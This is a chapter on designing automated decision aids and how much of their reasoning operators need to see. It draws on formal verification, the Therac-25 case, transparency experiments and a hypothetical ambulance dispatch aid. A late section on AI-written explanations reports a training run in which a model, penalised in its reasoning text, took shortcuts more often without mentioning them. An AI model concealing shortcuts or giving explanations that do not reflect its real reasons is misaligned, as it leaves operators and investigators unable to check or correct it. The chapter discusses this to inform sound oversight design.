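The aid that displays only "Send ambulance 7" bypasses six knowledge states. The table gives the main reason for keeping or dropping each one.

| Bypassed state | Main reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Which ambulances are free | The dispatcher cannot sensibly refuse ambulance 7 without knowing what else could go | Keep |
| How soon each could arrive | The dispatcher has to compare the delay with other costs | Keep |
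| Whether anything blocks the way | The dispatcher heard the radio message and the aid did not | Keep, which means showing the route |
| Which district would lose cover | The dispatcher must answer for it | Keep, after somebody programs the aid to work it out |
| What matters most | The dispatcher must answer for it, and the aid's rule considers only driving time | Keep, though training could cover the rule itself |
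| What result would meet the goal | The dispatcher can work it out from the other five | No separate display |

In the blocked road example, the dispatcher needs to see the route that the aid has assumed. A general warning about road closures would add little, so the item missing from the screen may not be the knowledge state itself.

Nearly everything in this table must stay visible because the aid took over the part of the decision that involves judgement. A designer who asked the same questions could hide much of the aid's other work. The dispatcher has no obvious use for the speed assumed for each stretch of road, or for the position of every ambulance already carrying a patient. The service's engineers would need those speeds if they turned out to be wrong, but probably not during a call.

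### Experts skip states too

One objection is that good operators also skip some of these states. Nobody would ask the police call handler who recognised an emergency from shouting to go through the whole ladder first. If experts decide well without a knowledge state, it seems odd to insist that software supply it.

The objection is right about what operators have in mind at a given moment, and making an experienced dispatcher read six facts before every call would be a mistake. But an expert who has not formed a knowledge state can usually still form it, while the operator of a silent aid usually cannot. If the caller says that the shouting comes from a television, the handler can go back and ask what is happening. A dispatcher who sees only "Send ambulance 7" has no comparable source to consult.

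To return to a skipped step, an operator needs a reason to doubt the aid's answer, the data for that step, and enough skill and time. An aid that doesn't show the steps behind its answer can remove any of these. A designer can therefore ask whether this operator could work out a knowledge state before the decision takes effect if the aid's answer were wrong, instead of asking whether an expert would think of it.

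An expert may fail this test if their skill at a step has faded, and someone using automation may pass it. An aid that lets the dispatcher open the list of ambulances and routes in two seconds provides a way back that a tired expert with a paper map might not have. The result can also differ between two people at the same desk. A veteran may know that the quickest road from ambulance 7's station is Mill Road, while a colleague who trained with the aid has never had to learn the roads. Designers should apply the test to the least experienced person who will work alone.

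### When two machine states can share one indication

All of these questions depend on the designer thinking of the right situation. Engineers can automate part of the search for such situations with formal verification, in which they describe a system mathematically and a program checks every state the description allows. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that this is attractive for automation that people supervise because failures can come from unexpected interactions between the parts.

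Heymann and Degani (2007), in *Formal Analysis and Automatic Generation of User Interfaces*, give a test for deciding which machine states a display has to keep apart. The designer needs a model of the machine, with its states and everything that can move it from one to another. The designer also sorts the machine states into groups that the operator's task requires them to distinguish. The operator works from a simpler picture of the machine, which comes from the display and the manual and treats some machine states as the same. That picture can mislead the operator in three ways:

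- In an **error state**, it puts the machine in one group when the machine is in another.
- In a **restricting state**, it leaves out a change that the operator can in fact trigger, perhaps by accident.
- In an **augmenting state**, it includes a change that the machine will not make.

To avoid all three, two machine states may share an indication only if they are compatible, which requires three conditions:

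1. Both states belong to the same group for the operator's task.
2. The operator can trigger the same changes in both.
3. If the same event happens in both, whether a person or the machine causes it, the two states that follow are also compatible.

The last condition requires checking more than the labels of the two states, because states with the same label can lead to states with different labels two steps later. A program therefore rules out the pairs that fail immediately, then repeatedly rules out any pair that leads to one already ruled out, until it finds no more.

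Heymann and Degani use the example of a vehicle transmission with eight internal states: three low gears, two medium gears and three high gears. The driver has to know whether the transmission is in low, medium or high. The transmission changes gear automatically within each range, and the driver moves a lever to change range.

Eight states make 28 pairs. In 21 of them, the two gears belong to different ranges, so the pair fails the first condition. That leaves three pairs of low gears, one pair of medium gears and three pairs of high gears. Pushing the lever up from the first or second low gear leads to medium, but from the third it leads to high, so the third low gear can't share an indication with either of the other two.

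The first and second low gears can't be merged either, even though the lever does the same thing in both. An automatic upshift takes the first to the second and the second to the third, and the test has already shown that the second and third are incompatible. Only four compatible pairs remain, the medium pair and the three high pairs, so the display needs five indications: low 1, low 2, low 3, medium and high.

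A display that showed only "low", "medium" and "high" would always be correct, but a driver in low could not predict what the lever would do. Designers who check only whether everything on a display is true would miss this problem.

The result is stricter than some drivers would need. A driver who looked at the display before every move of the lever could manage with one indication for the first two low gears and another for the third. That driver would always know what moving the lever would do, but could not predict whether the next automatic upshift would change its effect. Under Heymann and Degani's test, the operator must also be able to follow the machine through automatic changes, which matters more if the operator has other things to watch.

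They apply the same reasoning to a kind of aircraft autopilot that John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes. A pilot might select a climb of 2,000 feet per minute with a limit of 27,000 feet. Near the limit, the autopilot switches by itself to a capture mode, which eases the aircraft into level flight.

In Heymann and Degani's example, the pilot changes the target altitude after capture has begun. The aircraft then either descends to the new altitude or keeps climbing, depending on where the new altitude lies relative to a reference altitude that the autopilot stores but does not display. The pilot sees the same display beforehand and takes the same action in both cases, so the two machine states fail the third condition.

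The pilot may know that capture mode is active, which altitude the aircraft is passing and even the rule the autopilot will apply, but still can't tell what will happen without the reference altitude. On a decision ladder, the missing state is the consequence of the pilot's own next action. Designers may overlook this state if they think of consequences only as things the plant or the weather will do.

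### What an operator could possibly know

Heymann and Degani's test checks whether an operator can follow what the machine is doing. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) consider whether the operator could recognise that something is wrong. They adapt a logic of knowledge that computer scientists developed for reasoning about what follows from the information available to each computer in a network.

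The logic treats the operator, the machine and the environment as three agents. Each has a local state, which contains all the information available to it at that moment. The operator knows a fact only if it is true in every possible situation where the operator's local state would be the same. Moses and Shamo give the example of a car with a warning light for low brake fluid. When the light is off, the driver can't know whether the fluid is leaking, because the light would also be off during a slow leak if the fluid had not yet dropped to the critical level. If the light may be broken, the driver can't even know that there is enough fluid.

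This definition is too generous for people, since it credits them with every logical consequence of what they know. On this definition, a chess player would know the outcome of a perfectly played match after the first move. It also rules out false beliefs, which bad displays often produce. Moses and Shamo therefore build the operator's knowledge in three layers:

- **Explicit knowledge** is what the interface provides, including sounds. A pilot on final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and that the landing gear is up.
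- **Automatic knowledge** is what a competent person sees at once from this. The aircraft is not ready to land.
- **Deduced knowledge** comes from rules the operator has learned. The pilot must abandon the approach and climb away.

Moses and Shamo allow only one round of deduction, so the operator can't use one deduced conclusion to reach another. If *f* reads the facts from the operator's local state *l*, *a* adds the automatic conclusions and *d* applies the learned rules once, the operator's knowledge is *d*(*a*(*f*(*l*))). They accept that real operators sometimes reason for longer, but a designer should not count on this in a fast emergency.

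Moses and Shamo then set two criteria. The operator's knowledge is sound if everything in it is true. It is adequate if it is sound and the operator always knows when the system is in an unacceptable state. The operators at Three Mile Island had unsound knowledge because they concluded from the indicator light that the valve was closed. As an example of a display that is accurate but inadequate, Moses and Shamo imagine a cost-cutting designer who gives a pilot one light for "wheels up". When it goes out, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, and landing is safe only if they are locked down.

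They also prove that if an operator's knowledge is sound, anything the operator knows in this limited, human sense is also known under the stricter definition. The reverse is more useful to a designer. If an acceptable situation and an unacceptable one give the operator exactly the same local state, no learned rule can reliably tell them apart, because any rule would lead to the same response in both and that response would be wrong in one of them. More training in reading the display cannot fix this, so the designer has to change the information the operator gets.

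### The Therac-25

Moses and Shamo test their logic on the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator finished entering the treatment data, then went back and corrected it so quickly that the machine never registered the change. The screen displayed the new values, but the machine treated the patient using the old ones.

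In the model, the operator's local state has two parts: the data (none, original or edited) and the machine's status (not ready, ready or treating). The unacceptable state is one where the machine is treating but has not processed the edit.

They compare two sequences of events that leave the operator with the same information, that the data has been edited and the machine is treating. In the first, the machine processes the original data, the operator edits it, the machine processes the edit, and treatment begins correctly. In the second, the operator edits the data while the machine is still processing the original version. The machine then signals that it is ready and treats the patient with the old values.

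The operator therefore can't know that the treatment is wrong, and no adequate set of rules exists for this design. The operator's knowledge is also not sound, because when the machine signals that it is ready after an edit, the operator concludes, sometimes wrongly, that it is ready to give the edited treatment.

The proof depends on how much the operator can remember in the model. The local state records that somebody has edited the data, but not how fast, or whether the machine had signalled that it was ready before the edit. An operator who remembered the order of events might have been able to distinguish the two sequences Moses and Shamo compare, but only someone who already knew about the fault would have had a reason to watch the order. A hospital that knew about the fault could have told operators to wait after every edit, which would have prevented the dangerous sequence without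 making it visible.

Moses and Shamo propose instead changing the interface so that any edit turns the ready indicator red and blocks further action until the machine has processed the new data. The ready signal then appears only when the machine is ready, and they prove that the operator's knowledge is both sound and adequate under this design. They also say that designers should not add an indicator for every missing fact.

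Their logic also shows what is missing in the ambulance example more precisely than the informal questions do. Suppose the dispatcher has learned the rule "If a road is closed and the ambulance's route uses it, the ambulance will be late." The dispatcher knows from the radio message that Mill Road is closed. But the fact that ambulance 7 will use Mill Road is in the aid and not in the dispatcher's local state, so the dispatcher can't apply the rule. If the screen showed the route, one round of deduction would reveal the delay. Deciding to send ambulance 4 instead would take another round, so a cautious designer would also show the arrival times.

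### What the formal tests cannot cover

Passing either test shows only that an operator could know something. Moses and Shamo assume that people notice and understand whatever the interface shows, and immediately draw every conclusion the model allows. On that assumption, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* would have known that their position was an estimate, because the receiver displayed "DR". Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why better assumptions are hard to find. Engineers can model a machine because they design it, but a model of a person has to account for psychological and social influences that are hard to express mathematically.

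A failed test is stronger evidence than a pass. If an operator with perfect attention could not know something, a tired operator can't know it either, and the designer doesn't need an experiment to show this.

The machine model must also be accurate. Heymann and Degani's test requires a full specification in which each event has only one result in each state. Moses and Shamo also assume that the Therac-25 behaves deterministically and that nothing in it breaks. They knew where its faults were before they built the model. If they had modelled the machine as its designers intended it to work, the model would have processed every edit and the original interface would have passed.

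The designer also has to decide in advance what the operator needs to distinguish. A mechanic who had to know which high gear was slipping would need three indications where the driver needs one. The specification can't include situations nobody anticipated, so even with the tests, designers still have to ask what an operator would need in one.

Comparing every pair of states is hardest for software that learns from data. An engineer can do it for eight gears, but DeepMind's hurricane model has no comparable list of named states. Even if researchers could divide its internal activity into states, there would be far too many to compare by hand.

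### Formal work under uncertainty

*What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) relaxes some of these requirements by allowing actions to have uncertain results. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of an agent that acts without always knowing which state it is in. Researchers usually take the agent's observations as given and look for the best way to act. Konsta and colleagues instead ask which states the agent must be able to tell apart, using a limited number of different observations, to do the task well enough.

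In one of their examples, an agent starts on a line, one or two steps to the left or right of its goal. Each move succeeds only some of the time. If the agent can observe how far away it is but not on which side, no fixed rule for moving works from every starting point. If it can observe only the side, it always moves toward the goal and does as well as an agent that knows its exact position. Both designs give the agent two possible observations, but it can use only the side to decide which way to move.

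In another example, the agent starts on any square of a three-by-three grid except the goal, which is in the bottom right corner. With a sensor on every square, it needs 2.25 steps on average. The average is the same with sensors on only the two squares above the goal, because the agent can move right until it reaches a sensor and then move down. If the two sensors are instead on the middle and right-hand squares of the top row, the average rises to 2.75 steps.

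Konsta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind. If the agent may only follow a fixed rule that assigns one action to each observation, the problem becomes solvable but NP-complete, so the known exact methods can take impractically long on large cases. In *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Zvizdenco, Veiga Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) developed a method that handles problems about 1,000 times larger and runs about 100,000 times faster.

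These methods still need a complete model, including the probabilities, and a task fixed in advance. They also find the least information that an ideal agent needs to act well. The agent on the grid never learns which row it is in unless it meets a sensor, but a person who had to explain a decision or cope with a blocked square would probably want to know the row. A designer can use this minimum as a lower limit on what to show, but not as a reason to remove everything else.

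Another approach verifies what the operator is told about a learned model's reliability, rather than the model's internal states. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a pilot's interface that shows which sensor the system is using, which it recommends, and how large a discrepancy it has found. The interface also alerts the pilot when the active sensor is unreliable, and the pilot can accept or reject the alert. The researchers write a formal contract for each component that states what it must guarantee, so that they can verify a large system piece by piece, including how the pilot and the automation should interact.

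This is easier than explaining a neural network, and close to what the *Royal Majesty*'s officers needed. But the proof covers only what happens after the system identifies an unreliable sensor. If the system fails to identify it, the pilot gets no alert.

### Using past decisions to find what people know

With enough records, a designer can also test, without looking inside a model, whether people know facts that it lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes looking for groups of "algorithmically indistinguishable" cases, which no algorithm in a chosen class can usefully tell apart. If people's judgements still predict outcomes within such a group, the people must be using something that the algorithms aren't. Moses and Shamo instead look for situations that the operator can't distinguish.

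*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies a simpler version to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which doctors use to assess patients with bleeding in the upper gut. Among patients with the same score, doctors' decisions still predicted who was at risk of serious harm, for most values of the score, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for hospital admission. An aid that displayed only the score and a recommendation would therefore leave out information the doctors were using. The result applies only to this score, and a better algorithm might capture some of what the doctors noticed.

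In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure how much the information in a person's judgement could add to an AI's prediction. They estimate the best result an ideal decision-maker could achieve with the prediction alone, then with both the prediction and the judgement, and take the difference.

Their running example is whether to take an umbrella, where getting wet loses 100 points and carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50. If an AI gives a 30% chance of rain on a set of days, leaving the umbrella at home loses 30 points on average and taking it loses 35, so leaving it is better. But a person might see that half of these days are cloudy, with a 50% chance of rain, and half are clear, with a 10% chance. Taking the umbrella only on cloudy days reduces the average loss to 17.5 points, so looking at the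 sky saves an average of 12.5 points per day for someone who already has the AI's forecast.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the marginal value of an AI's information as what it adds to what the person already knows. This value can be close to zero for an expert even when the same information would help a beginner a great deal. A designer deciding what to put on a crowded screen should care more about marginal value than about how accurate the AI is by itself.

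For learned models, these methods do not require a list of internal states. They instead need many past cases with known outcomes, so they could not have helped Cummings and Guerlain with a job that nobody had done. They also show that people know something useful but may not reveal what it is, so the designer would still have to interview those people or add possible facts to the calculation one at a time.

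The records can also mislead. Guo and colleagues describe a standard arrangement in which people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. If dispatchers had instead spent a year confirming whatever the aid displayed, their decisions would match its recommendations almost exactly. The calculation would then indicate that they had no extra information, although they had heard every radio message.

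Averages also make rare facts look unimportant. If knowing about a closed road saved five minutes on one call in 500, the average saving would be 0.6 seconds per call, and a designer could easily decide to leave road closures off the screen. Guo and colleagues' second measure calculates the value of a piece of information only over the cases where it occurs. It would show the five-minute saving, but only if someone had been recording road closures.

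## Choosing how much to automate and what to display

Suppose the ambulance service has decided that its dispatchers must know which route ambulance 7 would take, how the other ambulances compare and which district would lose cover. It can give them this knowledge in at least five ways, which it can combine on one screen.

| Option | What the dispatcher would see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the step less | The free ambulances on a road map, without driving times | The dispatcher has to estimate the times |
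| Automate the step and show the result | "Send ambulance 7", with its route, the other ambulances' times and the loss of cover in Harbour | More to read, and perhaps more willingness to agree |
| Show status without a recommendation | The same times and cover, but no suggestion | The dispatcher has to choose on every call |
| Let the dispatcher choose first | No advice until the dispatcher picks an ambulance, then a comment if the aid disagrees | Help comes late |
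| Show the constraints | A map of how far each ambulance could get in 8 minutes, and which districts its departure would leave empty | Difficult to design, and dispatchers need training |

The dispatcher pays for each option in time and attention on every call, including the many calls where the aid is right.

### Automate the step less

An aid can stop lower on the ladder and leave the later steps to a person. Cummings and Guerlain, for example, kept the automated missile search but dropped the recommendation. With this kind of aid, the operator forms the later knowledge states by doing the work, and stays in practice. But the work takes longer and people make mistakes, as did the pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment who drew routes into headwinds.

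*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives a rough idea of the drawback, using a task much like the dispatcher's. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of detection, applied the weights shown on the screen, and adjusted for conditions such as rain on a vehicle's path. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right on 75% of the missions.

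On 20 practice missions without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds. When they had the recommendation but little of the reasoning behind it, they took less than 12 seconds and were right about as often. The comparison is rough because the students were still learning during practice, but it suggests that dropping a recommendation won't necessarily make decisions worse, especially if people do the step better than the aid does.

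The division of work need not be permanent. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises schemes that assign each task to either a person or a machine, because in fast-changing work the better choice depends on the circumstances. Members of human teams step in and out of each other's roles, and the paper argues that people and AI systems will need to do the same. A dispatcher could let the aid choose on busy nights and choose without it on quiet ones, which would also keep the dispatcher in practice. However, the dispatcher would then have to track another machine state, which is whether the aid is currently making the choices.

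### Automate the step and show the result

The computer can also do the whole step and display the knowledge states it passed through. Researchers call this automation transparency, but engineers in some other fields call a system transparent when its users don't notice it at all. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the first "seeing into" automation and the second "seeing through" it. They cite emails between the developers of the 737 MAX's MCAS software and the regulator as evidence that the developers intended pilots to see through the software. They accept that unseen automation can free operators' attention, but only if it is fail-safe.

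Many designers of transparent displays use the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels. For the ambulance aid, the display could show:

1. The goal and proposed action: send ambulance 7, to reach the patient as fast as possible.
2. The reasons: ambulance 7 needs 6 minutes by this route, while the others need 8 and 11.
3. The expected outcome and its uncertainty: ambulance 7 arrives at 14:16 if the roads are open, and Harbour has no free ambulance until about 15:00.

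Skraaning and colleagues found that designers interpreted the levels inconsistently, sometimes within one display. An experiment that finds a benefit from level 3 may therefore be weak evidence that another designer's level 3 will help.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experimental studies that compared more and less transparent automation. Greater transparency helped most clearly when people had to judge a computer's proposals or supervise automation and step in. The results were unclear in the six studies where people only watched, partly because participants had so little to do that researchers had little performance to measure.

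Showing more information did not usually increase workload. Only two studies found that it did. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other they had more text to read. The effect on speed was less consistent. Among the studies of proposals, one found slower responses, two found faster ones and one found no difference. In another study, airline pilots checked a computer's suggested landing sites less when the display was more transparent. This could mean that the display had already given them the information they needed, or that it had made them less careful.

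Twelve of the 17 studies used students or members of the public, and some had as few as ten participants. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues later tested 34 ship navigators, who had to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*). According to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that draws on this research, transparency affected awareness and task performance in collision avoidance, but not workload.

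### Why people still accept bad advice

In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, the more transparent display had bar graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for each condition included in the score. If the aid had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student could find the error by comparing the two.

| | Less reasoning shown | More reasoning shown |
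|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The students made better and faster decisions overall, but almost all of the improvement came from accepting correct advice more often. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined the results of six experiments with the same kind of task and found the same pattern. Showing the reasoning reduced workload and increased trust, but did not reliably help people reject wrong advice. All six experiments came from the same research programme, so the pattern may depend partly on the task.

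People may not check an aid's reasoning closely if they expect it to be right. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, told participants beforehand how reliable the aid was. Seeing more of its reasoning helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. This is a problem for designers because people will be least prepared to catch a good aid's rare mistakes.

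However, these experiments do not quite test what happens when automation hides a knowledge state. The students always had the map, the vehicles' figures and the conditions, so they could have worked out the answer with either display. The ambulance dispatcher can't do this from a screen that shows only "Send ambulance 7". Adding the route might therefore help the dispatcher reject wrong advice much more than a graph would help students who could already reconstruct the reasoning, but the vehicle experiments do not show by how much.

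A designer might save space by showing the automation's reasoning only when the operator presses a button. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. On average, the students opened the extra information on only 41% of missions, although it appeared without delay and did not clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never opened it. Students opened it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than either fixed display. A button is therefore a poor place for information that operators have no reason to notice is missing, such as the fact that a route follows a closed road.

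Stating how confident the aid is has similar limits. Some students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the aid was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. These labels were accurate, but they didn't show what might be wrong with the advice. Students rejected 74% of the aid's wrong advice when it was somewhat confident, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted less of its right advice when it was less confident, 87% instead of 91%, and the labels brought no overall benefit.

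### Show status without a recommendation

A status display leaves the choice to the operator. The computer may still gather and analyse the data. It could show the dispatcher that ambulance 7 is 6 minutes away and is Harbour's last free ambulance, but the dispatcher would have to decide what to do. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*. They sorted 361 requirements from standards, reports and research papers, and separated information that makes a situation visible from information meant to influence a decision.

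The main argument for a status display is that its mistakes may do less harm than a wrong recommendation, as with the icing displays that Sarter and Schroeder tested. The drawback is that the operator takes longer to choose an action. In the vehicle experiment, a recommendation saved a little over two seconds, but choosing among 15 ambulances would probably take much longer than choosing between two vehicles.

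Status displays can also show what the automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that tested such displays with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, the automation consisted of many small controllers and protective devices, each acting on one part of the plant. The new displays showed their activity next to the equipment they affected, with more detail on separate screens.

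According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the crews responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex. Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, when they received verbal messages about what equipment had failed and why. In terms of the decision ladder, those messages supplied the system state as well as an observation.

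In the third experiment, one program ran the procedures for starting up the whole plant, and extra displays showed its current step, past and planned actions, and any alerts. These displays, however, did not change the crews' awareness or workload, and crews that had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may not have had enough attention to watch both the plant and the program, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. The ambulance service would therefore do better to draw the route on the map that dispatchers already watch than to show it in another window.

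Status information is also of little use to operators who don't know what it implies. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed while approaching Amsterdam. A failure in its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had affected the autothrottle, which controls engine power. *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (Amelink, 2010) quotes the Dutch Safety Board's finding that only one indication, the word "RETARD", referred to the autothrottle's incorrect mode. The Board concluded that the crew could not understand what it meant because they did not know how the altimeter failure and the autothrottle were connected. A display that passes Heymann and Degani's test for merging indications can still have this problem if the operator has never learned the rule for interpreting an indication.

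An aid's status also includes its limits. Mavridou and colleagues' taxonomy gives the example of a decision aid that notifies the person when it lacks enough data to make a recommendation. The ambulance aid could do this if it lost an ambulance's position, but it could not detect a missing radio message. A permanent note that driving times do not account for road closures would be accurate, but dispatchers would probably stop noticing it within weeks.

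### Let the operator decide first

With a critiquing system, the operator makes a choice and the computer displays a comment only if it detects a problem. Suppose the dispatcher picks ambulance 7 without thinking about Harbour. A critic that tracks cover could display, "This leaves Harbour without a free ambulance for about 50 minutes; ambulance 4 would not." The comment needs to include the reason, because "Ambulance 4 recommended" would contradict the dispatcher's choice without giving them a basis for deciding between the two ambulances.

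This option makes the best use of facts that only the operator knows. A dispatcher who has heard about Mill Road can take it into account before any recommendation appears. If the aid then flags ambulance 7 as quicker than the one chosen, the dispatcher knows why that is wrong. The operator also keeps practising the whole decision.

With a critic, every decision takes at least as long as it would without an aid, and the advice comes after the operator has started to commit to a choice. If the ambulance leaves as soon as the dispatcher picks it, acting on a comment three seconds later may mean turning it round. Silence could mean that the critic found nothing wrong or that it has stopped working, so the display needs to show that the critic has checked the decision.

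People may also resist advice that contradicts what they already believe. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid that was right 87% of the time. The students had learned that ships should normally turn right to pass behind another vessel. They followed the aid's advice 89% of the time when it agreed with this rule, but only 63% of the time when it recommended a left turn. Those who ignored the aid generally passed much closer to the other ship.

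Pharmer and colleagues then added the rule to the aid's calculations and explained this to a new group of 72 students before they started. This group followed the advice more often and steered more safely. Because the aid had also changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanation. Still, explaining beforehand what an aid considers takes no time during the decision. Similar training could help operators who use a critic, because an operator who knows what the critic checks can tell whether an objection covers anything new.

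In Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues' first experiment, students had six seconds at the start of each mission to study the conditions and weightings before they saw the aid's advice. Showing them the aid's reasoning did not improve their decisions. The researchers suspect that the early look may have weakened the benefit of seeing the reasoning, perhaps because students had already noticed what mattered. But they also mixed the two kinds of display from one mission to the next, which may have stopped students from developing a consistent way to use the extra information.

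### Show the constraints on the choice

An ecological display shows what the situation allows, so that operators can work out an action for themselves even when no procedure covers the situation. In *Methodology Comparison for Designing a Decision-making Support System*, Reitsma, van Paassen and Mulder (2019) explain that airliner checklists work well if conditions match those their writers had in mind, but that nobody can write one for every possible situation. In an unanticipated situation, the crew has to work out the task from what the aircraft and its surroundings will permit.

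Amelink's display for landing an aircraft is a good example. A descending pilot has to control height and speed together, because an aircraft can exchange one for the other. Its total energy, divided by its weight, is

*h* + *v*²/2*g*

where *h* is height, *v* is speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The result is a height in metres. Suppose the aircraft should be at 300 metres with a speed of 70 metres per second. The speed is worth another 250 metres of height, so the total should be 550.

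If the aircraft is at 330 metres but flying at only about 66 metres per second, the total is still roughly 550. The pilot can lower the nose to turn the extra height into speed, without changing the engine power. If the aircraft is flying at 70 metres per second at the same height, the total is 580. Lowering the nose would then make it too fast, so the pilot has to lose energy, for example by reducing power. Separate height and speed readings contain this information, but the pilot has to combine them.

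Amelink added the energy information to a display that already showed the planned path as a tunnel in the sky. In a preliminary evaluation, the combined display appeared to help pilots fly the approach. He expected it to change how they used the throttle and the elevator, the control that raises or lowers the nose, rather than to make their flying more accurate. He also studied an automatic flight control system that works on the same energy principles. Pilots who see the flight in terms of energy should find such a system easier to follow.

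In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues tentatively suggested that ecological displays might reduce or even reverse the harm that more automation does when it fails. These displays are demanding to design, because someone has to find the constraints and then invent a way to draw them. Reitsma and colleagues compared two methods for doing this and preferred applied cognitive work analysis to the better-known ecological interface design. They found that its model was easier to extend and that its steps led more directly from the model to display requirements.

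For the ambulance service, the constraints are mainly distance, roads and cover. If the map showed the area each ambulance could reach in 8 minutes, a dispatcher could see that ambulance 7 reaches Westfield only by Mill Road. The aid would still have no data on the lorry, but the dispatcher could see what the closure changes. The map would also help when no recommendation makes sense, such as when a flood closes half the roads in the county.

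### When an AI model writes the explanation

The ambulance aid's display shows its reasons accurately because the driving times on the screen are the numbers the aid compared. The graphs in the vehicle experiments also showed the aid's reasons accurately, since they left out anything it did not take into account. A written explanation from an AI language model is not guaranteed to match how the model reached its answer.

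A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. If it has already answered "Send ambulance 7", it can give sensible reasons for that answer whether or not those reasons led to it. Having the model write out its reasoning first can help, because it can then use that text to reach its answer. But other influences on the answer may not appear in the text.

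Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. The model discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Skraaning and colleagues separate two requirements for automation. It is comprehensible if operators can understand and predict it, and traceable if investigators can find out afterwards how and why it failed. A fluent explanation that omits what produced an AI aid's answer won't help operators predict the next answer or investigators trace the last one, even if it seems to make the aid comprehensible. Such an explanation could also do harm, because accurate reasoning already makes people more willing to agree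 with an aid, and inaccurate reasoning would probably do the same without giving them a way to find the error.

Such an explanation can still give the operator a claim to check. If a language model wrote that a trough would turn a hurricane northeast, a forecaster could look for the trough on a weather chart. Finding the trough would support the forecast but would not show that the forecasting model had used it.

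A safer display for an AI ambulance aid would start with facts that ordinary software can record, such as the ambulances considered, the age of each position report and the route. The service could then add the written explanation, labeled as the model's own account. Engineers can also test explanations by changing the inputs. If the explanation cites ambulance 7's short drive, they can lengthen the drive to 20 minutes and run the model again. If the model still chooses ambulance 7 but gives a different reason, the original explanation was at best incomplete. Passing this test on one call does not guarantee an accurate explanation on the next.

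### The ambulance aid over 1,000 decisions

A hypothetical example shows how these benefits and drawbacks might compare. Suppose the aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. When the screen shows only the recommendation, dispatchers catch 30% of the wrong recommendations and refuse 2% of the good ones. When it also shows the knowledge states behind the recommendation, they catch 70% of the wrong ones but refuse 4% of the good ones, because the extra information gives them more reasons to doubt good advice.

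| | States hidden | States shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, out of 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Good advice refused, out of 950 | 19 | 38 |
| Total errors | 54 | 53 |
| Total cost, if following wrong advice costs 10 and refusing good advice costs 1 | 369 | 188 |

The fuller display prevents 20 cases of following wrong advice but causes 19 cases of refusing good advice, because even a small rise in refusals adds up over 950 good recommendations. The total number of errors barely changes, but some errors do more harm than others. If following wrong advice sends an ambulance down a closed road, and refusing good advice usually means sending the second-best ambulance, the fuller display reduces the total harm by almost half.

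The result also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If only 5 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, the losses would be almost equal, at about 55 each. With an even more reliable aid, showing the states would do more harm than good unless the loss from following wrong advice were more than ten times the loss from refusing good advice.

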